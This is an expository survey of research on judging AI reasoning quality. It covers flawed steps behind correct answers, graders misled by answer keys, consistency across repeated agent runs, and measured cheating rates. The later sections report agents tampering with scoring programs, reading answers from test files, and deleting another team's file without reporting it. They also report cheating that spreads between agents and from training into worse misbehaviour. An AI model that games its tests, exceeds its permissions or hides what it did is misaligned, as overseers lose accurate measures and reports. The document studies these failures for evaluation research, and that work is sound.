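| All except exploratory or repaired ones | 16 | 10% |
| Only those in the calculation or argument for the answer | 9 | 6% |
| Only those that leave the answer without a valid argument | 2 | 1% |

In the other lucky case, a model had to count how many values in a certain spectrum lie below 14. Its reasoning wrongly treated every value except zero as one of an identical pair. The two nonzero values below 14 are actually different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but the model's count of three was still correct. With a cutoff of 11.8, the correct count would have been two, but the model's reasoning would have given an odd number, because it left only zero unpaired.

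### How far the annotators agreed

Physicists read 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all of them, and GPT-5.5 argued against its labels. Claude gave a final verdict after seeing these arguments and GPT-5.5's own independent labels. The lead author then settled the disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label.

Human and AI labels for the same solutions agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 79.3% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. When both marked a faulty step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance. In a pilot, six human annotators labelled 18 solutions, and pairs of them agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

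The two sides agreed on 79% of 174 solutions, so they disagreed about whether about 36 of them contained an error. That is more than the 24 solutions that make up the 16%. The lead author decided a label for 16 of those 24. Some of these disputes were probably about which step was wrong, not whether any was. But if the author had found no error in any of the 16, the share would have been 5%. The true figure could also be higher than 16%, because the labelling process used the correct answers, and a subtle mistake is easier to overlook in a solution that reaches the correct answer.

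Disagreement about which step is wrong has little effect on the 16%, since readers who blame different steps still agree that the solution is flawed. It matters more to a developer who wants to score each step and has to know which one to mark down.

Only two answers lacked a valid argument, which is reassuring, but two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if all the labels are right, the long-run share of such answers on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 5%.

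### Giving graders the answer key

Few developers can pay physicists to read every trace, so many use language models as graders and often give them the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether having the answer makes graders better at checking reasoning. Eight models of very different strength looked for the first false step in each solution, once without the answer and once with an answer labelled as known to be correct. The labelled answer came with a warning that a correct answer can follow from faulty steps.

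The researchers measured success by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions that a grader flags and the share of clean ones it passes. A grader that guesses scores 0.5. The graders' mean score rose from 0.637 to 0.796 when they had the answer.

A program that only compares final answers would have scored higher still. It would flag the 83 solutions with wrong answers, all of which contained an error, and pass the other 154. It would therefore catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and pass all 130 clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of

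(83/107 + 130/130) / 2 = (0.776 + 1) / 2 = 0.888.

It would do this without reading a single step, and it would miss every one of the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers.

The graders' gains followed the same pattern. The share of errors they caught rose by 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers, but fell by 8 points (confidence interval −20 to +3) on the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers. These results give no evidence that the answer helped when graders had to check the argument itself, although 24 solutions are too few to rule out a small benefit.

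A grader can reasonably treat a solution as less likely to contain an error if its answer is correct. In this collection, 45% of all solutions contained an error, but only 16% of those with correct answers did. However, knowing that the answer is correct doesn't help a grader distinguish the 24 solutions that contain errors from the rest of the 154 with correct answers.

A second experiment, with seven of the graders, kept each solution the same and changed only the answer the graders were told was correct. When they were given the solution's own wrong answer, they flagged the solution 66 points less often than with the real answer and 39 points less often than with no answer. In 177 cases, a grader working without an answer had found the exact faulty step. Graders then passed the solution in only two of these cases when given the real answer, but in 98 when given the wrong one.

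When the researchers instead paired clean solutions with a wrong answer key, flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the grader placed the error in a step in the middle of the solution, where the annotators had found nothing wrong. Wrong keys misled stronger graders too. Claude Fable 5, the best grader without a key, flagged 83% of the wrong solutions when it had no key and 19% when it had one that matched their mistakes.

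A process score from a grader with an answer key is therefore partly an outcome score. If a developer tests such a grader on a mix of right and wrong answers, the grader will look better at checking steps than it is. The developer should also test it without the key, and report separately how many errors it catches behind correct answers. Strong graders can check many solutions accurately without a key. Fable 5 caught 73% of the flawed solutions and passed 96% of the clean ones that way.

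Real answer keys also contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. A grader using a wrong key will tend to overlook faulty steps that lead to the key's answer, and may invent a fault in a solution that reaches the right one. A developer who trains on those step scores would pass both mistakes on to the model.

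Graders also miss more errors behind correct answers in mathematics. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on competition solutions in which people had marked the reasoning errors. The model detected 93.5% of the errors when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right. Preliminary experiments in the same paper suggest that graders do better when given a reference solution with its reasoning written out, which lets them check the steps as well as the final answer.

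### What counts as a defect

Other audits give quite different figures. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four language models read traces independently and then debate their findings, with one of the four also serving as moderator. The jury read 1,920 traces that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super wrote for the 30 problems of a 2026 American mathematics competition. It found an average of 0.99 defects per trace when the answer was correct and 4.86 when it was wrong. For defects it rated "fatal", the averages were 0.17 and 2.31.

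The difference suggests that the jury was detecting something related to success. Correct traces averaged about one defect each, but the jury found defects that it didn't rate neutral in only 505 of the 1,536 correct traces (33%). Those 505 had about three defects each, and the rest had almost none.

This is still twice the 16% in the physics audit, and the definitions explain some of the difference. Yeadon and colleagues counted only false claims, so a model could leave out part of a proof without penalty. The jury also recorded unproven assumptions, incomplete lists of cases and solutions that broke off early. In one trace, the model argued that a certain pairing of numbers was unique but considered only swaps between two of them. The pairing is unique, but the jury recorded a major defect because the proof was incomplete. That step might well have passed under the physics rules.

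The jury's instructions reserve "fatal" for steps that state a false general rule, because a model trained on the trace might learn the rule. A slip in one calculation is only "major", even if it makes the answer wrong. This scale is sensible for choosing training data, but it means that a trace with a "fatal" defect can still reach a correct answer.

Longer traces can also look worse because they have more steps that could contain an error, even when the reasoning in each step is equally good. The Nemotron traces averaged about 154 steps, while the flawed physics solutions typically had 10 to 13. If each step had an independent 1% chance of containing an error, a ten-step solution would contain at least one about 10% of the time, and a 154-step trace about 79% of the time.

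No person checked the jury's findings on these traces. A similar jury with one more member had been tested on hard mathematics problems with human labels. About 80% of the steps it flagged were real errors, and it found 75% of the errors. False alarms probably make up a larger share of this jury's findings, because traces with correct answers contain fewer real errors.

Some researchers define good reasoning in ways that have even less to do with false steps. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares only traces with correct answers and penalizes needless repetition. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) scores the form of an argument, such as whether a claim follows a piece of evidence, without checking that either is true. The violin solution might do well on that measure, since it offers a reason for its conclusion.

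Percentages can also mislead when they are shares of flawed traces instead of correct answers. *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning from supplied texts, reports that 49.5% of traces with at least one "unfaithful" step still reached the correct answer. The share of correct answers that had a flawed trace can be different. In the physics audit, 22% of flawed solutions had correct answers, while 16% of correct answers had flawed solutions. For the jury, the figures are 58% and 33%. *GRACE* also uses "unfaithful" to mean that the supplied text doesn't support the step. In one of its examples, a model ignores the text and uses a correct fact from memory.

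Mathematical proof sets a stricter standard, because a proof has to justify its conclusion completely. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports human checks of the proofs that came with correct final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers, but their proofs differed a great deal in quality. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. Much stronger models have replaced all three, so this figure is weak evidence about current systems. But the comparison shows that models with similar final-answer accuracy can differ widely in how well they justify their answers.

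### When the steps are medical decisions

A mistake that a physicist corrects two lines later usually does no harm, but a doctor can't always undo one. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 medical cases to AI systems in stages. At each stage, a system had to choose tests and treatments and decide where the patient should go next, using only the information available by then. Annotators with clinical backgrounds rated every decision in a sample of 300 complete runs, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements.

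When AI systems worked through 96 admissions to a Chinese hospital's cardiology department, 55% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The share was 76% for American hospital records and 40% for shorter written cases. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 92% of its runs on the Chinese cases, and 35% of those runs included a potentially harmful decision. The most common fault was failing to do something urgent. No patient was at risk, because the systems only made recommendations about past cases.

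The raters knew each patient's final diagnosis but were instructed to judge each decision on the evidence available when the system made it, so they did not penalize a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supported it. An evidentialist would approve of that rule, but the raters also faulted systems for leaving out actions, which can include tests that would have produced more evidence. A system that never orders a heart scan might reach exactly the conclusions its evidence supports and still put the patient in danger, much as George's belief about second-hand smoke fitted the little he had read.

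These percentages depend heavily on who decides what is harmful. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors for potential harm, and their agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model grader rated 50% of all decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% based on the clinicians' ratings. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compared human and model grading of university-level proofs, found that model graders were too lenient instead, giving credit for coherent mathematics that was irrelevant to the problem. So a developer can't correct for model graders by assuming that they are always too lenient or always too harsh.

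### Validity and faithfulness

The physics and mathematics audits test whether a trace is valid, meaning that its steps are correct and support the conclusion. They don't test whether it is faithful, meaning that the written steps reflect what produced the answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure both.

A trace can be valid or faithful without being both. If the pharmacy model classifies two drugs as safe based on how their names sound, then writes a flawless argument from the interaction table, its trace is valid but unfaithful. If the model in the violin case really did choose "down" based on the amplitude, its trace is faithful but invalid.

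*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives examples of traces that seem to leave something out. The researchers estimated, at each step, how strongly a model already favoured each possible answer. In one case, a small model's estimated probability for its answer passed 80% at the second step, but the trace didn't state the answer until the sixth. Another model's estimated probability for its answer jumped from 12% to 67% while it wrote only that it was substituting x = 3 into an equation. In a third case, a model argued for option C while its estimated probability for option B was 72%.

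These are selected examples from fairly small models, and the probabilities are indirect measurements. The early answer may also have an innocent explanation. Someone who sees the answer to a problem after two lines may use the next four to check it, and those lines may still be an honest account of that check. The disagreement between B and C is harder to explain innocently.

Estimates of how often traces leave out what drove the answer depend a good deal on the test, and there is no agreed rate for current models. Some researchers change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes. Nwadike and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers paraphrased the reasoning, cut it short or inserted errors, and the answers often stayed the same, which suggests a weak connection between the trace and the answer. Other researchers give the model a hint and check whether it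 mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava, in 2025 work that Nwadike and colleagues discuss, object that a model can leave out a hint that still influenced the written steps, and that those steps may then have led to the answer. Measured faithfulness can be substantially higher under different criteria or with more samples from the model.

Some conclusions of an audit hold whether or not the trace is faithful, because they are about something the model produced that other people may use. If every step of a proof is correct, the theorem is true, however the model found it. If the explanation of the violin mute confuses amplitude with frequency, a student who reads it will learn incorrect physics. If a medical system recommends sending an unstable patient home, the recommendation is dangerous whatever reasoning led to it.

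Conclusions about why the model gave its answer need more support. Yeadon and colleagues say that the models in their two cases "essentially got lucky", but this follows only if the traces are faithful. The model may have used the fact that added mass lowers a resonance frequency to answer "down", and then written a careless explanation. Conversely, in the 130 clean solutions, a model could have reproduced a memorized answer to a published question and written a sound derivation to go with it.

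### Lucky answers and well-founded belief

Suppose the trace in the violin case is faithful. Outcome scoring gives the answer full marks, but an evidentialist can object that the answer isn't well-founded. The model may have had excellent evidence for "down" in what it learned about vibrating objects, but it relied on an irrelevant fact about amplitude, just as Alfred relied on the sound of a sentence.

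A responsibilist may add that a careful reasoner would have checked which parameter the question asked about, but both sides agree that the answer is defective. Lucky correct answers therefore give us good reason not to rely on outcome scores alone, but no reason to prefer responsibilism to evidentialism.

The physics labels don't correspond exactly to well-founded belief, though, because they record whether steps are true, not whether the model had good grounds for them. Suppose a model follows a misprinted table, as in one version of the pharmacy case, but the error is too small to change a rounded answer. The annotators would mark the step as false, but an evidentialist could still call the final answer well-founded. (Many philosophers would hesitate to call an answer knowledge if it rested on a falsehood, but that is a further demand.)

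The labels can also be too generous. A model might assert without grounds that a series converges, and happen to be right. The annotators' rules accept an unsupported but plausible claim unless it is false, so this solution could count as clean even though its answer depended on a guess. To find such cases, an auditor would have to check what evidence the model had for each step. That is harder than checking whether the step is true, and annotators would probably agree about it even less often.

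Each of the three models wrote only one solution per question. The audit can therefore show that a model confused two parameters in the violin problem, but not whether it would make the same mistake if asked again.

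## Repeated tests of whether models reason the same way

To find out whether a model would repeat a mistake, researchers have to give it the same task several times. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University gave repeated tasks to 15 models working as agents, which could use tools and take a series of actions. The oldest dated from early 2024, and the newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

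The agents attempted two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, which has 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second was 26 airline customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench. The Princeton group left out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

Each agent ran every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, tools that failed 20% of the time, and data in unfamiliar formats. They switched off the random sampling of words in models that allowed it, so the models may vary more in ordinary use than in these tests.

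### Scoring sameness

The main measure is outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, then

outcome consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

The formula comes from the variance of the results. For a task with success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². A task therefore scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

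Suppose agent A always solves the same six of ten tasks and always fails the other four, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task on each run.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency, from the true success rates | 1 | 0.04 |
| Outcome consistency to expect from five runs | 1 | 0.23 |
| Average chance of at least one success in five runs | 60% | 99% |
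| Average chance of five successes in a row | 60% | 8% |

A benchmark that reports only accuracy doesn't distinguish these agents. But an airline could safely give agent A the six tasks it always solves, while it couldn't safely give agent B any task.

Agent B looks steadier over five runs than it is, because by chance it will succeed at some tasks four or five times and at others only once or twice. If the true consistency is c, the expected score over K runs is c + (1 − c)/K. For agent B, this is 0.04 + 0.96/5, or about 0.23. Even an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average over five runs.

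An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1 for consistency, so the score is of little use without the accuracy figure. Consistency also depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent with 60% accuracy can have a consistency as low as 0.04, but one with 90% accuracy can't score below 0.64, because it fails too rarely for its results to vary more. Some increase in consistency therefore comes automatically as models become more accurate.

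Two further measures compare the actions the agent took to reach its result. One compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs. The other compares the order of the actions. It takes the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's sequence into another's, and divides it by the length of the longer sequence.

For example, an agent might search, read, calculate and answer in one run, and calculate, search, read and answer in the next. The action frequencies are identical, so the runs score 1 on the first measure. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits (delete "calculate" and insert it elsewhere) across four actions, so they score 0.5 on the second. Neither measure assesses whether the actions were sensible, so an agent that opens the wrong file first in every run is rated as consistent as one that opens the right file.

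The researchers found that outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but the order of those actions varied much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways. The models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but many were sensitive to rewording of the instructions.

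An overall score, which averaged consistency, robustness to such changes and the accuracy of the models' stated confidence, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. These small gains are more surprising because rising accuracy alone should have raised consistency. All three companies have since released newer models, so the scores may no longer describe the best agents. The study also used only one set of tools and instructions for each benchmark, and a different set-up might make the same model more consistent.

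### Systematic and random mistakes

A mistake is systematic if it is the agent's usual answer to a task, and random if the agent usually gets the task right. Agents A and B are both wrong 40% of the time, but all of A's mistakes are systematic and all of B's are random.

Suppose the tasks are yes-or-no questions. If a developer runs agent B five times on each and takes the majority answer, its accuracy rises from 60% to 68%. With 101 runs, it rises to about 98%. Repeated runs leave agent A at 60%, but with a single test that has known answers, she can find the four tasks in ten that it gets wrong and give those to a person. She can't do this with agent B, because it has no fixed set of tasks that it gets wrong.

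Agreement between runs is also a better sign of a correct answer for agent B than for agent A. When all five of agent B's answers agree, they are right 88% of the time, whereas agent A's five answers always agree and are right 60% of the time. Without an answer key, repeated runs can show how much an agent varies but not whether its usual answer is correct.

The same distinction applies to reasoning. If the model that confused amplitude with frequency in the violin problem does so in one run out of twenty, the error is a slip that another run will probably expose. If it does so in all twenty, it has misunderstood the physics, and every copy of it will make the same mistake.

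Even when a question has no agreed answer, researchers can separate random changes in a model's answers from systematic ones. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) studied moral advice using 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Four models that are now old (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged who was at fault.

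The researchers asked each model about each unaltered dilemma three times and took the most common verdict as the model's usual one. Depending on the model, the verdict varied in 4% to 13% of cases even though the prompt stayed the same. They then altered the story in ways meant to preserve the moral conflict and counted how often the verdict differed from the usual one.

Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. That is within the models' ordinary variation, so most of those flips were probably random. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's vocabulary, flipped 24.3%. Random variation can't explain a rate that high, so the models must have been responding to how the story was told. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the small edits but flipped when the point of view changed.

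Changing how the question was asked seemed to matter even more. In a sample of 1,200 cases, verdicts under differently structured prompts agreed only 67.6% of the time. One of the changes was to ask for the explanation before the verdict. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, though, because the researchers sampled each type of verdict equally, including cases in which nobody was to blame, where verdicts flipped most easily.

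Some changes of verdict were defensible. In some versions, the narrator added that they had reacted this way before, and the models then blamed the narrator more often. A person giving advice might reasonably do the same, since a pattern of bad behaviour is evidence about who is at fault. A change of verdict would be harder to defend if it happened only because the story said "she" instead of "I".

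### When a good reasoner should change its answer

A careful reasoner keeps her view when someone rephrases the question and changes it when someone gives her good evidence that she is wrong. A model that scores high on consistency across identical runs could be either careful or stubborn, because the evidence never changes between the runs.

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes testing for this directly. A researcher makes some changes that should affect the answer and others that shouldn't, then checks whether the model responds only to the first kind. For the pharmacy model, the developer would change a row in the interaction table, as in the earlier test, and also reorder the rows, which shouldn't affect the answer. The invented figures below show why she needs both edits.

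| How the model answers | Answer changes when the rows are reordered | Answer changes when the relevant row changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the table and follows it | 2% | 97% | 95 points |
| Goes by the sound of the drug names | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Guesses "safe" or "dangerous" at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The model that bases its answers on the sound of the names is the most consistent of the three and would get a perfect consistency score. Only the difference between the last two percentages distinguishes the model that uses the table from the other two.

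Kim and Kim add that the right part of the reasoning should change. If new evidence contradicts one piece of a hypothesis, a model that replaces that piece is more likely to have learned from the evidence than one that starts again with an unrelated guess. They compare two systems that both fail at first and later give the same correct answer. One works out why its first proposal failed and repairs it, while the other produces new proposals until one passes. Kim and Kim accept both as legitimate ways to solve a problem, but only the first system has revised its hypothesis because of evidence. Counting the attempts helps to distinguish them, because a system that is merely searching will usually need more.

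Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments of this kind. Two other studies from 2026 have measured parts of what they describe.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) examines how stable a model's belief is given the other claims it treats as plausible. In the paper's example, a model gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is therefore more fragile than its belief about Paris, although the two look about equally strong when each is considered alone.

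They define the stability of a belief P as

stability = (number of statements x for which the probability of P given x stays above the threshold for belief) / (number of statements x),

where x ranges over every other statement in the test that the model doesn't reject. If a model doesn't reject 200 other statements, and P stays above the threshold given 176 of them, its stability is 0.88.

The researchers estimated these probabilities from the models' internal activity instead of asking the models for them. They trained a separate program, called a probe, to estimate from this activity whether a model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They then gave the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and applied a probe to the resulting activity. The results therefore depend on how well the probes work.

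Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, typical stability was 0.88 for statements about where cities are, 0.74 for statements about what words mean and 0.71 for statements about which drugs treat which conditions. How strongly a model believed a statement explained less than half of the variation in stability. The researchers also challenged the models repeatedly in conversation and compared beliefs that the models held equally strongly. The less stable beliefs changed more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

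So the measure predicts something about behaviour that the strength of a belief doesn't. But false beliefs can be stable too, so a high stability score can't distinguish a well-supported belief from a dogmatic one. Whether a model should keep its answer depends on what the challenge contains. A well-supported answer should barely change if a user only repeats "Are you sure?", but if the user pastes in a safety warning about the drug, a model that doesn't adjust its answer is ignoring evidence.

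### Noticing a conflict and reporting it

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested what agents do when sources contradict each other or contradict what the model already believes. They looked for three things that a humble inquirer would do:

- notice the conflict while working;
- take a further step to resolve it, such as a new search;
- tell the user about any doubt that remains.

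The tests covered five agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenHands. In the simplest test, an agent got a factual question with two short passages. Accuracy fell sharply when the passages contradicted each other. GPT-5 got 58.4% right when the passages agreed and 3.2% when they didn't.

The researchers also used three collections of harder research tasks, choosing questions for which the model started with a confident but wrong answer. The most accurate agents were the least likely to express uncertainty when they were wrong. According to the fitted trend line, low-accuracy agents expressed uncertainty in about 38% of their wrong answers, compared with fewer than 10% for high-accuracy agents.

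Strong agents may resolve most of the conflicts they notice, which could partly explain the trend, since their remaining mistakes would be ones they never had reason to doubt. The explanation is incomplete because Claude Code was the best at noticing conflicts and still often failed to mention them in its wrong answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that training may also discourage models from admitting doubt, since "I don't know" never earns credit and a guess might. The trend itself is tentative because it is based on only five combinations of model and software.

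Models admitted uncertainty in far more of their wrong answers when a short instruction told them to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On one collection, the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that admitted uncertainty rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. For Claude Code, the share rose from 13.9% to 60.8%. These models could evidently express doubt but usually didn't unless told to.

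The rise is also easy to overrate because the score counts only wrong answers. An agent that ended every answer with "I may be mistaken" would get 100%, but its users would learn nothing about which answers to check. To see whether the instruction made the agents better at recognizing their errors, a researcher would have to compare how often they expressed doubt in wrong answers and in right ones.

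### Measuring a bad habit

Cheating is an easier habit to count than carefulness, because a log often shows whether an agent took a forbidden shortcut. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

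| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts cases where an agent tampers with the program that scores the task, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

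The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Smaller gaps are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the tests provide little evidence on whether it cheats more or less than a model that scored 7%.

An average also hides the difference between agent A and agent B. A model that scores 8% might cheat every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or in 8% of runs in every scenario. The first pattern is a serious problem in two kinds of situation, which the developer could identify and perhaps fix, while a model with the second pattern could cheat in any situation. As Faisal notes, Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment separately, which should help readers see which pattern fits better.

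Cheating rates also depend on the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the web for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's files. Outcome scoring had counted these cheated solutions as passes.

The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system. In four models, the warnings seemed to increase cheating, but some of those increases may be chance because each model attempted each task only once per prompt.

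*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so the problem is not confined to one company's tests. A developer measuring a model's cheating rate has to specify the instructions as well as the tasks, much as a psychologist has to report participants' mood.

### From one kind of task to another

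A habit worth relying on would show up in tasks unlike those used to measure it, but most of these studies weren't designed to test this. The Princeton group used two very different benchmarks and found that newer models didn't reliably become more consistent on both. Dies and colleagues found that a model's beliefs were more stable about cities than about drugs, and that different models tended to have trouble with the same statements. When they adjusted for how strongly each model believed a statement, 99% of pairwise comparisons between models showed some agreement about which statements were unusually fragile. Stability seems to depend a good deal on the statement, as people's behaviour depends on the situation.

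Sun and colleagues gave the same agents three collections of complex tasks, so their results could be used to check whether an agent that admits doubt in one collection also does so in another. But they treated each agent's result on each collection as a separate data point, and five combinations of model and software would be too few to establish a pattern anyway.

The evidence about cheating is better. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, 94% cheated.

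Vaid then gave agents a new problem and a new, empty record. Among those who had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. Because the experiments varied what agents saw, the difference is good evidence that seeing the cheat caused more cheating on the new problem.

The earlier round does affect later behavior, but this probably doesn't reflect a trait of the model. All the agents came from the same six models, and the earlier round was presumably still in the text they were working from. A new copy of the same model, with no memory of the cheat, would start again at a cheating rate of about one in three. Measuring only agents that had seen the cheat would therefore badly overestimate how often the model usually cheats.

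Training can produce more lasting habits because it changes the model itself. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If so, at least one bad habit spreads beyond the tasks where the model learned it. Good habits may not spread as easily, because a model can try to "get the reward by any means" on almost any task, while checking a drug table and checking a proof take different skills.

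A researcher could use Gray Swan's 11 environments to test whether models have a general tendency to cheat. She could rank the 20 models by how often they cheat in half of the environments, then see how well the ranking predicts cheating in the other half. The two halves should contain different kinds of tasks, such as office work in one and programming in the other. More runs in the same environments wouldn't help, for the same reason that a psychologist can't rely on the Spearman-Brown formula when all the observations come from one day. The researcher would also face the generality problem again, because she would have to decide which environments count as alike before seeing the results.

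A successful prediction would show that a tendency carries over from one kind of task to another, whether or not it is a vice. The same design could test a good habit. A developer could measure how often each of several models opens the drug interaction file before answering, then give them contracts with a clause that contradicts the summary on the first page, and count how many models read as far as the clause. The prompt should not include an instruction to check, because an instruction sharply raised the rate at which Sun and colleagues' agents admitted doubt. If the models that opened the drug interaction file most often also found the clause, the developer would have some reason to expect them to check a third kind of document.
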